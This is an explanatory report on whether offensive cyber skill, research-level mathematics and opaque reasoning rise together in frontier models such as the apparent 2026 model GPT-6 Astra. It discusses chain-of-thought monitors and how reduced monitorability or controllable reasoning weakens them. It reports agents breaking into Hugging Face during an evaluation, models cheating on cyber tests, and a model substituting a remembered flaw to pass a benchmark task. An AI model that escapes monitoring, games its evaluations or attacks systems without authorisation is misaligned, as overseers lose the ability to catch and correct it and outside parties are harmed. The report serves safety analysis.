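# Offensive cyber capability, advanced mathematics and opaque reasoning in frontier AI models: whether they arise together

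## The question, and how it arose in 2026

Testers look for three properties in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date: offensive cyber capability, research-level mathematics and opaque reasoning. Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find software flaws and turn them into working attacks. Research-level mathematics means proving results that mathematicians had left open. Reasoning is opaque when it affects a model's answer but does not appear in readable text, or appears in text that is unintelligible or does not match what the model computed.

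In August and September 2026, OpenAI reported that a single model, GPT-6 Astra, had solved open mathematical problems, had found and exploited unknown flaws in well-defended software, and was harder to supervise through its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) asks what happens when a model's abilities grow while its reasoning gets harder to monitor. The combination may be an accident of one company's training, or it may be typical of advanced models. The second possibility would be worse, because reading a model's reasoning is one of the ways developers catch it misusing its other skills.

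### How a reasoning model works, and why people read what it writes

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which they call pretraining. A reasoning model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the text that preceded a good score more likely. On hard problems, a good score usually follows a long stretch of working. Models trained this way learn to try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that results in mid-2023 first convinced him the method would scale.

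The working is the model's chain of thought (CoT), the intermediate steps it writes before it answers or acts. When the model operates a computer, it writes some chain of thought, runs a command, gets the result back as text, and writes again, in a loop that can go on for hours.

A standard network passes its data through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token, which limits how many steps, each depending on the last, it can take before it must write something. This limit is its serial depth. To solve a problem that needs more steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as most people need paper to multiply two long numbers. So on hard enough problems, some of the reasoning has to be written out, though not necessarily in plain English.

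Developers use this by running a monitor, a second model that reads the first model's chain of thought, its actions or both, and flags misbehaviour. A model's monitorability is how well the monitor can infer facts about the model's behaviour from what the monitor is allowed to see. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is more monitorable than one that leaves the intention out.

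A model's actions are sometimes enough to reveal misconduct. If it deletes a company's files, the problem is clear without reading its chain of thought. Misconduct is harder to identify when it looks the same as honest failure. A model that does poor work on safety research, for example, may lack the skill or may have held back on purpose. Its actions alone would do little to show which, as OpenAI acknowledges in the system card, but its chain of thought might reveal the reason.

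There are several ways to lose that window. A model may become able to solve a problem with little or no writing. It may learn to shape its chain of thought on request, which researchers call CoT controllability. Or its designers may change the network so that it does more computing before each token. A looped transformer, also known as a recurrent-depth model, does this by passing its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes, which raises the serial depth. In March 2026, OpenAI announced its findings on controllability under the title *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. The idea is that a model that cannot reshape its reasoning when told to probably cannot disguise it either. Six months later, the company reported that Astra was much better at controlling its chain of thought.

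### Zero-days, exploits and thresholds

Nearly all large programs contain mistakes, and some of those mistakes let an outsider make the software do things it should not. A flaw that the software's maintainers do not know about is called a zero-day, because they have had zero days to fix it. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw. Building one takes a lot of work, and the flaw is of no use to an attacker until somebody has done it. A hardened system, which has several layers of defence, may require a chain of exploits that each get past one layer.

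A capability threshold is a level of a named dangerous capability at which a developer's own rules, or a law, require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's rules are its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023 and which covers biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its two cyber levels are High and Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restates the Critical test, and either of two conditions is enough to meet it:

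- the model can find zero-days and build working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems, with no human intervention;
- the model can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI had placed earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol among them, at High.

A Critical rating does not forbid release. It obliges OpenAI to have stronger safeguards in place, both while it develops the model and before it ships it. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) the company named two routes to severe harm that those safeguards must close. Malicious people may use the model. Or the model may take a harmful action that nobody authorised. The second route had stopped being hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI agents running a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI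 models. (Astra was not involved, OpenAI says.)

A developer can guard against malicious users by training the model to refuse and by filtering requests. To guard against a model acting on its own, OpenAI relies first on alignment, meaning the model's disposition to stay within its bounds, and then on monitors that read its reasoning and actions and can halt its work. Monitoring matters more as the model's cyber skills become more dangerous, but a monitor that reads reasoning becomes less effective as that reasoning gets harder to read.

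### August and September 2026

On 1 August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had produced new results on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs*, 2 August 2026). The announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, described the problems as open for at least a decade and originally said that no one had made progress on them in that time. OpenAI changed the second claim after mathematicians objected that two of the results drew on recent papers without proper credit (Scientific American, *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*).

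Six days later, on 7 August, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal evaluations. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet tighter security rules, and put monitors on every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. OpenAI said these monitors read the chain of thought.

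On 1 September, with more evidence, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at Critical. According to Gizmodo, the technology publication The Information reported the same day that Astra used a looped design. Fortune (2026) explained that part of a looped model's reasoning never appears in natural language. It also quoted a response to the report from Pachocki and several colleagues, who said the alarm it caused was undue because OpenAI had limited how much Astra relied on looping.

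OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, together with the system card and a summary, *Safety overview* (2026). Both documents list the Critical cyber rating and the fall in monitorability among the most important things to know about the launch, so OpenAI itself paired the two. But it also reported that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often in its tests than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that most of the worrying findings came from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring.

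On 10 November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) generalised the point about monitoring. It concluded from two admittedly imperfect proxies that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent. Eight days later, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back until its safety standards could be met.

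### Why mathematics is in the group

This report includes advanced mathematics because of what it indicates about a model and how testers use it. Proving a theorem is harmless in itself, and OpenAI's framework has no threshold for it.

A proof tests whether a model can sustain a long argument without error, since one false step invalidates it. Proofs can also be checked unusually reliably. OpenAI published its ten proofs with certificates in Lean, a formal language in which a small program either accepts a proof or rejects it. This removes the need to trust the model, but a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE noted. The skill does not seem to come only from narrow training. When an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős in geometry in May 2026, the company said that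 it was a general-purpose reasoning model with no special preparation for mathematics, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. A gain in mathematics may therefore be a sign of gains elsewhere in the same model, though this is only a reason to look for them.

Advanced mathematics is also directly linked to security, because modern encryption relies on problems that mathematicians believe to be hard. One of the ten August results concerns the closest vector problem, a question about regular grids of points in many dimensions that bears on post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. This result shows that the problem is hard even to solve approximately, so it does not break any encryption. But the same kind of ability can also help break encryption. A few days earlier, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his weblog, the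 rival developer Anthropic had used its model Claude Mythos Preview to discover cryptographic weaknesses.

The link to AI research is looser. Much of that research is applied mathematics and computer science, so a model that proves new theorems in those fields might speed it up. OpenAI's framework does have a High threshold for AI self-improvement, but the company judged that Astra falls short of it, even with its ability in research-level mathematics.

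Mathematics is also used to measure opacity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has a model answer competition problems without writing any reasoning. The measure is how long a skilled person would need to solve the problems that the model gets right half the time. Problems with numerical answers suit this test because, as OpenAI notes in the system card, a model that must give a number immediately cannot put its working elsewhere in its output.

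If testers measure opaque reasoning with mathematics problems, a model that improves only at mathematics will tend to look more opaque too. The choice of test therefore creates part of any correlation between mathematical ability and measured opacity.

### Three claims inside one phrase

The claim that the three properties arise together can mean that they *coexist* in one model. It can also mean that they *track* each other, so that an increase in one from model to model comes with increases in the others. Or it can mean *silent execution*, in which a model carries out the dangerous task, such as building an exploit for a zero-day, without readable reasoning. People easily confuse these claims, but none implies another, as some invented cases show.

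Suppose a laboratory trains a model that proves open theorems, finds zero-days and answers difficult puzzles with no written working. Its earlier models showed no pattern. One improved at mathematics but got worse at cyber tasks, and the next wrote out more of its reasoning than before. When the new model hunts for a zero-day, it writes pages of plain notes, and it fails if it isn't allowed to write them. All three properties are present in this model, but they did not increase together across the laboratory's models, and the model does not find zero-days through opaque reasoning.

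In a series of five weak models, scores on school algebra, spotting textbook software flaws and solving small puzzles without written reasoning could all rise slightly, in perfect step, from each model to the next. The three abilities would then track each other. But none of the models could prove an open conjecture or find a zero-day, so none would have all three properties or be able to do a dangerous task without written reasoning.

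A final hypothetical case is a specialised network that reads a program's code and outputs a working exploit with no text in between, which is silent execution. The network has no mathematical ability, so the three properties do not coexist in it. If the best mathematical models of the same period write out all their reasoning, the properties do not rise together across models either.

The events of August and September are mainly evidence about coexistence, and only if "one model" is read loosely. An internal version of Astra did the mathematics, while the published cyber results come from a configuration with special access for security work, which ordinary users do not get. Astra is better understood here as a family of closely related versions than as a single fixed model, though the differences between them are unlikely to overturn the finding.

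Showing that these traits rise together requires many models, preferably from several developers, all put through the same tests. Two successive models from one company are not enough, because any two traits that both increased will appear to move together. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic and Google have also reported mathematical advances, which provides part of the evidence. Whether their models' reasoning also became harder to read has to be measured separately.

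Of the three claims, silent execution bears most directly on safety, and neither of the other two establishes it. A model may solve competition problems without writing out its reasoning and still need a long chain of thought to break into a hardened system, which is usually a much longer task. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and concluded that the risk of evasion may largely be confined to tasks that need no chain of thought. If so, the risk depends heavily on which cyber tasks those are and how quickly their number grows.

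## How offensive cyber capability is measured, and how far it has risen

To break into a computer system, an attacker usually has to find a flaw, turn it into a working exploit, and then take many further steps to reach something worth stealing or damaging. A model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another, so testers have separate tests for each, along with some that combine them.

Most of the scores, like those from Astra's special-access configuration, come from models without the full safeguards that apply to ordinary users. OpenAI treats its own scores as a lower bound because better prompting, longer runs or different tools might raise them.

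### Finding a flaw

Companies often ship software as a binary, meaning machine code without the source code that programmers wrote. Anyone looking for flaws in a binary first has to work out what it does, which is called reverse engineering. SRE-Bench tests this skill by giving a model one of 262 binaries, built from 19 privately developed programs, to inspect and probe. Each binary is a challenge with six objectives, and OpenAI counts it as solved only if the model meets all six. With four tries at each challenge, Astra solved 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. Astra also wrote about a quarter as much text as GPT-5.6 Sol.

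The programs are private, so Astra probably wasn't trained on them, which makes this one of the cleaner comparisons. But understanding a program is only a step towards finding a vulnerability in it. And 99.2% is all but two of the 262, so the test can show almost no further improvement in Astra's successors.

SEC-bench Pro comes closer to the real task. It contains 183 known flaws in Chrome's and Firefox's JavaScript engines, the parts of the browsers that run code from web pages. For each flaw, the model has to produce an input that triggers it. This still leaves out most of an attack, since crashing a browser does not give an attacker control of it. OpenAI also found that the public grading program could not reliably determine whether a model had triggered the intended flaw or a different one, so the company had a second AI agent audit the attempts.

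AI models have also helped find flaws in real software, outside any benchmark. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found 271 flaws in version 150 of the browser with the help of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. An earlier effort with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, on version 148, had found 22, according to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive'*. This wasn't a controlled experiment, since the versions differ and Mozilla's staff may have worked differently the second time, but a twelvefold difference is a lot to attribute to those factors. The counts also don't show how many of the flaws an attacker could use.

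### From a flaw to an exploit

Astra's 100% on ExploitBench is the best-known measure of its cyber skills, but it is weak evidence. ExploitBench covers 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model starts with a lot of help: the source code, a short description of the flaw, the maintainers' later fix, and debugging tools. The score for each flaw depends on 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. A flaw earns full marks if one of five attempts reaches the top milestone.

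Astra got full marks even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. The test is therefore saturated, meaning it can no longer separate strong models from stronger ones.

The score is probably also contaminated, meaning that the model's training data included the answers or material close enough to help. In one task, Astra was given a flaw catalogued in 2023 and failed to build an exploit from it. It then recalled a different flaw, catalogued in 2024, and used that one to gain full control. Building an exploit from memory also takes skill, but the task was meant to measure a different skill.

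OpenAI responded by building an internal version with 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra reached full code execution on this set much more often than Sol, and used far less text. It also found two zero-days, which it could not have recalled from training, and used them in its exploits. Because the set is internal, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of the result.

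ExploitGym is larger and stricter. Of its 869 challenges, 502 involve ordinary programs, 181 involve V8 and 186 involve the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The model starts with a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and must use them to run code on a remote machine, with no partial credit. A second AI agent checks that the model used the intended flaw, a rule that would have disqualified the 2024 substitution. OpenAI reports that Astra beat Sol here too, especially when both had to keep their solutions short.

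OpenAI's agents were running ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face in July. The version of ExploitGym that OpenAI used for Astra stays offline throughout each run, partly to stop models from cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a score is reliable only if evaluators have checked how the model earned it.

### Doing both on real software

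Sandbox Bench includes the hardest part of finding a zero-day, which is knowing where to look. Tests that give the model a known flaw leave this out. A sandbox is an enclosure that keeps a program from accessing anything outside it. The model receives the source code of 22 programs similar to those OpenAI uses in its own containment systems, and has to break each one and recover a protected secret. All but one of the flaws are zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 of the 22 and Sol on one.

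Astra's success varied by type of target. It broke four of the five runtimes (programs that run other programs) but only five of the fourteen file parsers and one of the three proxies, which control traffic out of a network. OpenAI points out that further layers of security surround these components. The test is small and measures only an attack on the first layer. Even so, ten successes against one on flaws that were mostly unknown to the public is stronger evidence of capability than a perfect score on old flaws.

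OpenAI also had an outside security firm test the model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Irregular plants no flaws and lays out no route. The model gets a goal that testers can verify, and it may reach that goal through a zero-day or through a known flaw in a realistic configuration. Astra solved 86 challenges and Sol 34. Irregular had sorted the challenges in advance by how hard it expected them to be:

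| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

The labels are a poor guide to how difficult the challenges are for models. Sol did about equally well on the first three groups, and Astra solved more of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones. The table still shows a large improvement in all three groups, although Astra did not solve most of the Medium and Hard challenges.

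Astra had some serious successes, including finding a zero-day in the latest release of a widely used open-source database that let an attacker run commands on the server. Other successes need qualification. For instance, Astra gained control of a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox for that challenge. The sandbox is normally on, and an attacker would need a second exploit to escape it.

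OpenAI's own experts tested that harder case. They gave Astra the source code of a hardened browser and a hardened operating-system kernel, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 sub-agents (copies of the model working in parallel), and told it to find unknown flaws and compromise each target. The experts could monitor the work for safety and check the results, but they could not offer ideas or steer. In this kind of research, a human partner normally does much of the steering and redirects the agent when it gets stuck.

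In the browser test, Astra ran code outside the sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then found that the build lacked some of the public product's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official stable release. It succeeded after another 12 hours. In the kernel test, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of the machine within 12 hours. OpenAI is withholding the names of both products while their makers fix the flaws.

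Its 1 September announcement described the kernel exploit as a chain of several flaws, while its system card describes a single flaw. The outcome is the same in both.

### Attacks of many steps

A real intrusion usually continues from machine to machine after the first exploit, and one bad decision can waste hours of work. Irregular's CyScenarioBench has ten scenarios of this kind, in which the model must plan, adapt and recover from its own failures. Astra completed nine of them at least once, and Sol completed six. Astra was also more reliable, with a success rate of 59% averaged over all attempts, compared with 27% for Sol.

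Irregular also runs 22 short tasks that each test a single skill. Astra scored 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from Sol's 85%, and 100% at simulated network attacks, up from 94%. Its score for evasion, or getting past defences unnoticed, was barely higher than Sol's, at 52% against 51%. Evasion is the skill an attacker needs most against a network that people are monitoring.

The cyber ranges of the UK's AISI, which are simulated networks built for models to attack, mostly did not include such people. One of them, The Last Ones, is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over. The model starts with access to the network. No defender responds, there is no defensive software, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. For these reasons, AISI would not say whether Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the range, could attack a well-defended system.

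Mythos Preview did so in April 2026. A newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) then finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. AISI concluded that capability can jump without a new model release. This complicates any attempt to plot capability by model name.

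AISI spent five months building a harder test called Zero Energy. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate domains for corporate, management and research systems. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software runs on the machines. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Most importantly, AISI did not deliberately build in a route for attackers to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

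On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two models had solved Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the September model, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated fault cut one other run short. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

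The models were told only their objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research domain. They formed hypotheses about the services blocking them, ran experiments to test them, and built their own tools, drawing on cryptography among other fields. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while one by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

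AISI listed many caveats. It had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The range had automated protection but no security team, human or AI. One of the usual Windows security features was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or old equipment. The most awkward caveat is that a configuration error let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, though without a login, when AISI had meant them to break in from outside first. It plans to test the two starting positions separately.

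Some of these faults made the test easier than a real company's network. Others may have made it harder, since many real networks are less carefully secured than this one, according to the NCSC's response (reported in Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). That reasonably describes how well the models can attack a network that nobody is defending, but it is less clearly right about a defended one, which the range did not test.

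### Whether Astra meets the Critical test

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can either exploit zero-days unaided in "many hardened real-world critical systems" or carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. When OpenAI announced its verdict on Astra, it described the model in terms close to the first condition, as able to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems.

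Irregular's conclusion appears to contradict its own results. It saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven Elite challenges.

The Elite result is weaker evidence than it seems. If Astra had a one-in-five chance of solving each of the seven challenges, it would still fail all of them about a fifth of the time. The finding on hardened targets is stronger, but the two sets of tests had different conditions. OpenAI's experts let 64 sub-agents work on one target for up to 41 hours in total. AISI has found that raising the compute limit changes which tasks agents can solve, so differences in compute may explain part of the gap. The targets also differed. Irregular's published browser success came with the sandbox off, so it could not have counted as an attack on a fully hardened system, whereas the last stage of OpenAI's browser test used the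 official release.

So Irregular's result does not refute OpenAI's, but it does show how much depends on the word "many". OpenAI has described only two hardened targets in any detail, a browser and a kernel, and it isn't obvious that two counts as many. The wider results on FrontierCyber and Sandbox Bench show that Astra's skill extends to a range of real software, but according to Irregular that range does not include fully hardened systems. Outsiders can't settle the question while the product names and configurations are secret, though there are good reasons to keep them secret for now. On the published evidence alone, the first condition is plausible but unproven.

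Public evidence for the second condition was thin in September, when the best available was CyScenarioBench. Zero Energy provided stronger evidence. In it, the models were given an objective and no further guidance, and they worked out their own methods against a hardened network with no planted route, which comes very close to the condition's wording. An unintended head start and the absence of defenders weaken this evidence, though the condition does not mention defenders. OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as Critical was cautious at the time, but by December it was hard to dispute.

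A model with Critical capability is not necessarily unstoppable. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as cautioning that Zero Energy is not proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. It also quotes his call for organisations to fix known flaws "within hours, not days".

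### Other developers, and the speed of the rise

Anthropic's models also improved, and for part of 2026 OpenAI's were not ahead. AISI tests models on 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, covering reverse engineering, cryptography, and finding and exploiting flaws. On the expert-level tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 68.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 52.4% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 48.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 was also the second model to finish The Last Ones, in 2 of 10 attempts at first and 3 of 10 in a later report. Mythos Preview was the first to finish it, and did so in more of its attempts.

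The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes how, by the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5 were both close to completing all of The Last Ones. Sol then failed every attempt at Zero Energy, another range, which is a good reason not to treat a high score on an undefended network as general mastery.

Models whose weights anyone can download are also improving at cyber tasks. In July, AISI put the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro about four to seven months behind closed frontier models, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. On The Last Ones, the lag was about seven months. The skills are evidently spreading beyond a couple of laboratories, although these comparisons came before the Astra results.

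AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. It first estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing a little under threefold a year. It later revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that recent models have exceeded even the faster trend.

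These doubling times come from self-contained tasks, and AISI does not claim that they show when models will cross a particular threshold. Its failed prediction about Zero Energy shows that expert forecasts can also be too cautious. The Jakarta Post quotes AISI as saying in December that there was "currently no evidence" that the acceleration would slow.

The published results are too incomplete to show clearly whether cyber skill rises together with other abilities. The best models are close to the maximum score on the tests that compare several developers' models, such as The Last Ones. Zero Energy can still separate strong models, but AISI's published results on it cover only three models, all from OpenAI. AISI expects to test other laboratories' models.

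## How research-level mathematics is measured, and what models have proved

Testers give models three kinds of mathematical problems. Competition problems challenge gifted students, and the people who set them have full solutions. Research-level problems with a known answer are much harder, but someone has worked out the answer and kept it private. Open problems have no known solution. Solving one is the strongest evidence of mathematical ability but also the hardest to verify, because testers have nothing to compare the answer with.

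A program can mark a numerical answer instantly, but it cannot tell whether the model proved the answer or guessed it. A written proof shows the reasoning, but an expert has to check it. A computer can check every step of a formal proof written in a language such as Lean.

### Competitions and private answer keys

Competition mathematics was still a serious test in 2025. That year an unreleased OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. OpenAI said that the model scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal, and that three former Olympiad winners graded its written proofs. Prediction markets had put the chance of an AI gold by the end of the year below 20%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold*. AISI still uses competition problems in its tests of unwritten reasoning.

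FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, tests much more advanced mathematics and also uses private answer keys. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest tier, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

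Epoch addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems in June 2026, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. The early models may have lost credit for right answers because the official answers were wrong, and Epoch's changes may have made the set easier or harder overall.

But the errors can't account for much of the rise. Suppose that errors affected 42% of Tier 4 as well, and each one made a correct answer count as wrong. Then a model could have earned credit on only 29 of the original 50 problems, and the best model's two or three successes would be 7% to 10% of those. The errors distort scores in the middle of the range more. On the same assumptions, a perfect model would have scored only 58% on the original set. Older FrontierMath scores are therefore a poor basis for judging whether mathematical ability rises together with other skills.

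The Decoder reported that OpenAI's funding of the FrontierMath benchmark became public only after an OpenAI model had set a record on it. Testing models on open problems avoids the concern that someone has already seen the answers, because no answers are known.

### Checking a proof that nobody has seen before

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that proofs for research-level problems are hard to verify without expert review. First Proof is a set of problems that mathematicians had solved in their own work but whose solutions they had not yet published. In its second round, thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems, with two or three referees per submission, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Referees can judge whether a proof is new and well explained, which no program does reliably. But *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski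 and Bloom, 2026) points out that referees' verdicts are subjective and that the reviewing has to start again with every new model.

Some open problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check, such as a network with an unusual property that a program can test for directly. Epoch AI built an earlier set of unsolved problems in this format, and its *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes the set as an attempt to separate results by their significance. Most open problems don't fit the format because they call for a proof of a general statement. If no network with the required property exists, a model can't score, however long it searches.

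Lean can be used on far more problems, since it can check a proof or disproof of any conjecture that someone has stated in it. A model could still try to cheat by proving an easier statement that looks similar, redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or assuming the conclusion as an axiom. Epoch therefore uses a checker called Comparator, which requires the statement to be identical to a trusted copy, permits only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof from scratch.

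This reliability can require a much longer proof. In May, OpenAI's model disproved the unit-distance conjecture, an Erdős problem in geometry. The written proof was 18 pages long. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. A model can therefore find a correct proof and still fail a test that requires a Lean proof.

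A valid Lean proof also does not show that the written proof published beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrated this with a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave Astra a false proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the original equals 1 and the factorised version equals −1. They asked Astra to write this argument in Lean, but it instead found the right factors and produced a valid Lean proof. Anyone who checked only whether the Lean proof was valid might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

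### The Erdős set

The mathematician Terence Tao also pointed out in a 2026 lecture that companies announce successes and not failures, that they often don't disclose the cost, and that outsiders can't tell how much human mathematicians helped. Epoch designed FrontierMath Erdős to address these weaknesses. It contains 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 still unsolved there, taking only those for which a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

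Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with no human help and no internet access. The attempt ends when the model has a verified Lean proof, has spent $300, or has worked for 72 hours. A pre-release version of Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 resolved none.

Astra solving two problems and Sol none is weak evidence by itself that Astra is better. If the two models were equally good, both successes would go to Astra about a quarter of the time. Epoch's additional runs strengthen the evidence. Astra solved one of the two problems in all six of its attempts and the other in all four, always for less than $300. Sol failed at both with the same budget, which would be unlikely if it were as reliable as Astra on these problems.

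The additional runs, some with larger budgets, brought Astra's total to five of the 68 conjectures. Epoch spent over $220,000 on all its attempts, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. Its 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed. So in September Astra could reliably solve a few important open problems, but it still could not solve most such problems, at least when it also had to write the proof in Lean.

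Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, shows 17 of the problems solved by 29 October, many of them through a large release of proofs from OpenAI that month. Later models may be trained on those solutions, so Epoch plans to compare such models only on the problems still unsolved.

### One result in detail

Erdős's problem 1 dates from 1931, when he was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} qualifies, since every total from 0 to 15 arises in exactly one way. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also qualifies, and its largest number is smaller. Erdős wanted to know how small the largest number can be for a set of a given size.

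A set of *n* numbers has 2ⁿ possible selections, including the empty one, and each must have a different total. In the doubling set, the largest number is half of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets whose largest number is about 22% of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the largest number can never fall below some fixed positive fraction of 2ⁿ.

Astra proved that, however small a fraction one picks, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ. The proof constructs the sets from ever larger matrices (square tables of numbers) whose determinants shrink towards zero. It does not show how many numbers a set needs to get below a given fraction, though Adamczewski and Bloom think a little more work could show this. An older theorem still limits how fast the fraction can fall as the sets grow.

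Comparator accepted the Lean proof, so Erdős's conjecture is false as long as the Lean statement matches it. Bloom then studied the argument, found it more natural to express in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), and published a detailed sketch. He regards such sketches as placeholders until experts write full papers. Astra succeeded in two of four attempts, at costs of $405 and $1,384, which is why this disproof does not count towards its official score.

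### Astra's ten results

The ten results OpenAI announced in August came from the company's own tests, which had no fixed list of problems. The announcement says the tokens needed "to find solutions to these problems would cost roughly $2,000" at Sol's prices. Scientific American took this as the total for all ten, while Willison and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) took it as the cost of each.

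Both readings leave out the failed attempts. OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but it has not disclosed how many, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. With failures included, Epoch's official run cost about $10,000 for each problem solved. The difference between the two figures is weak evidence of how hard either group of problems was, because they measure different things.

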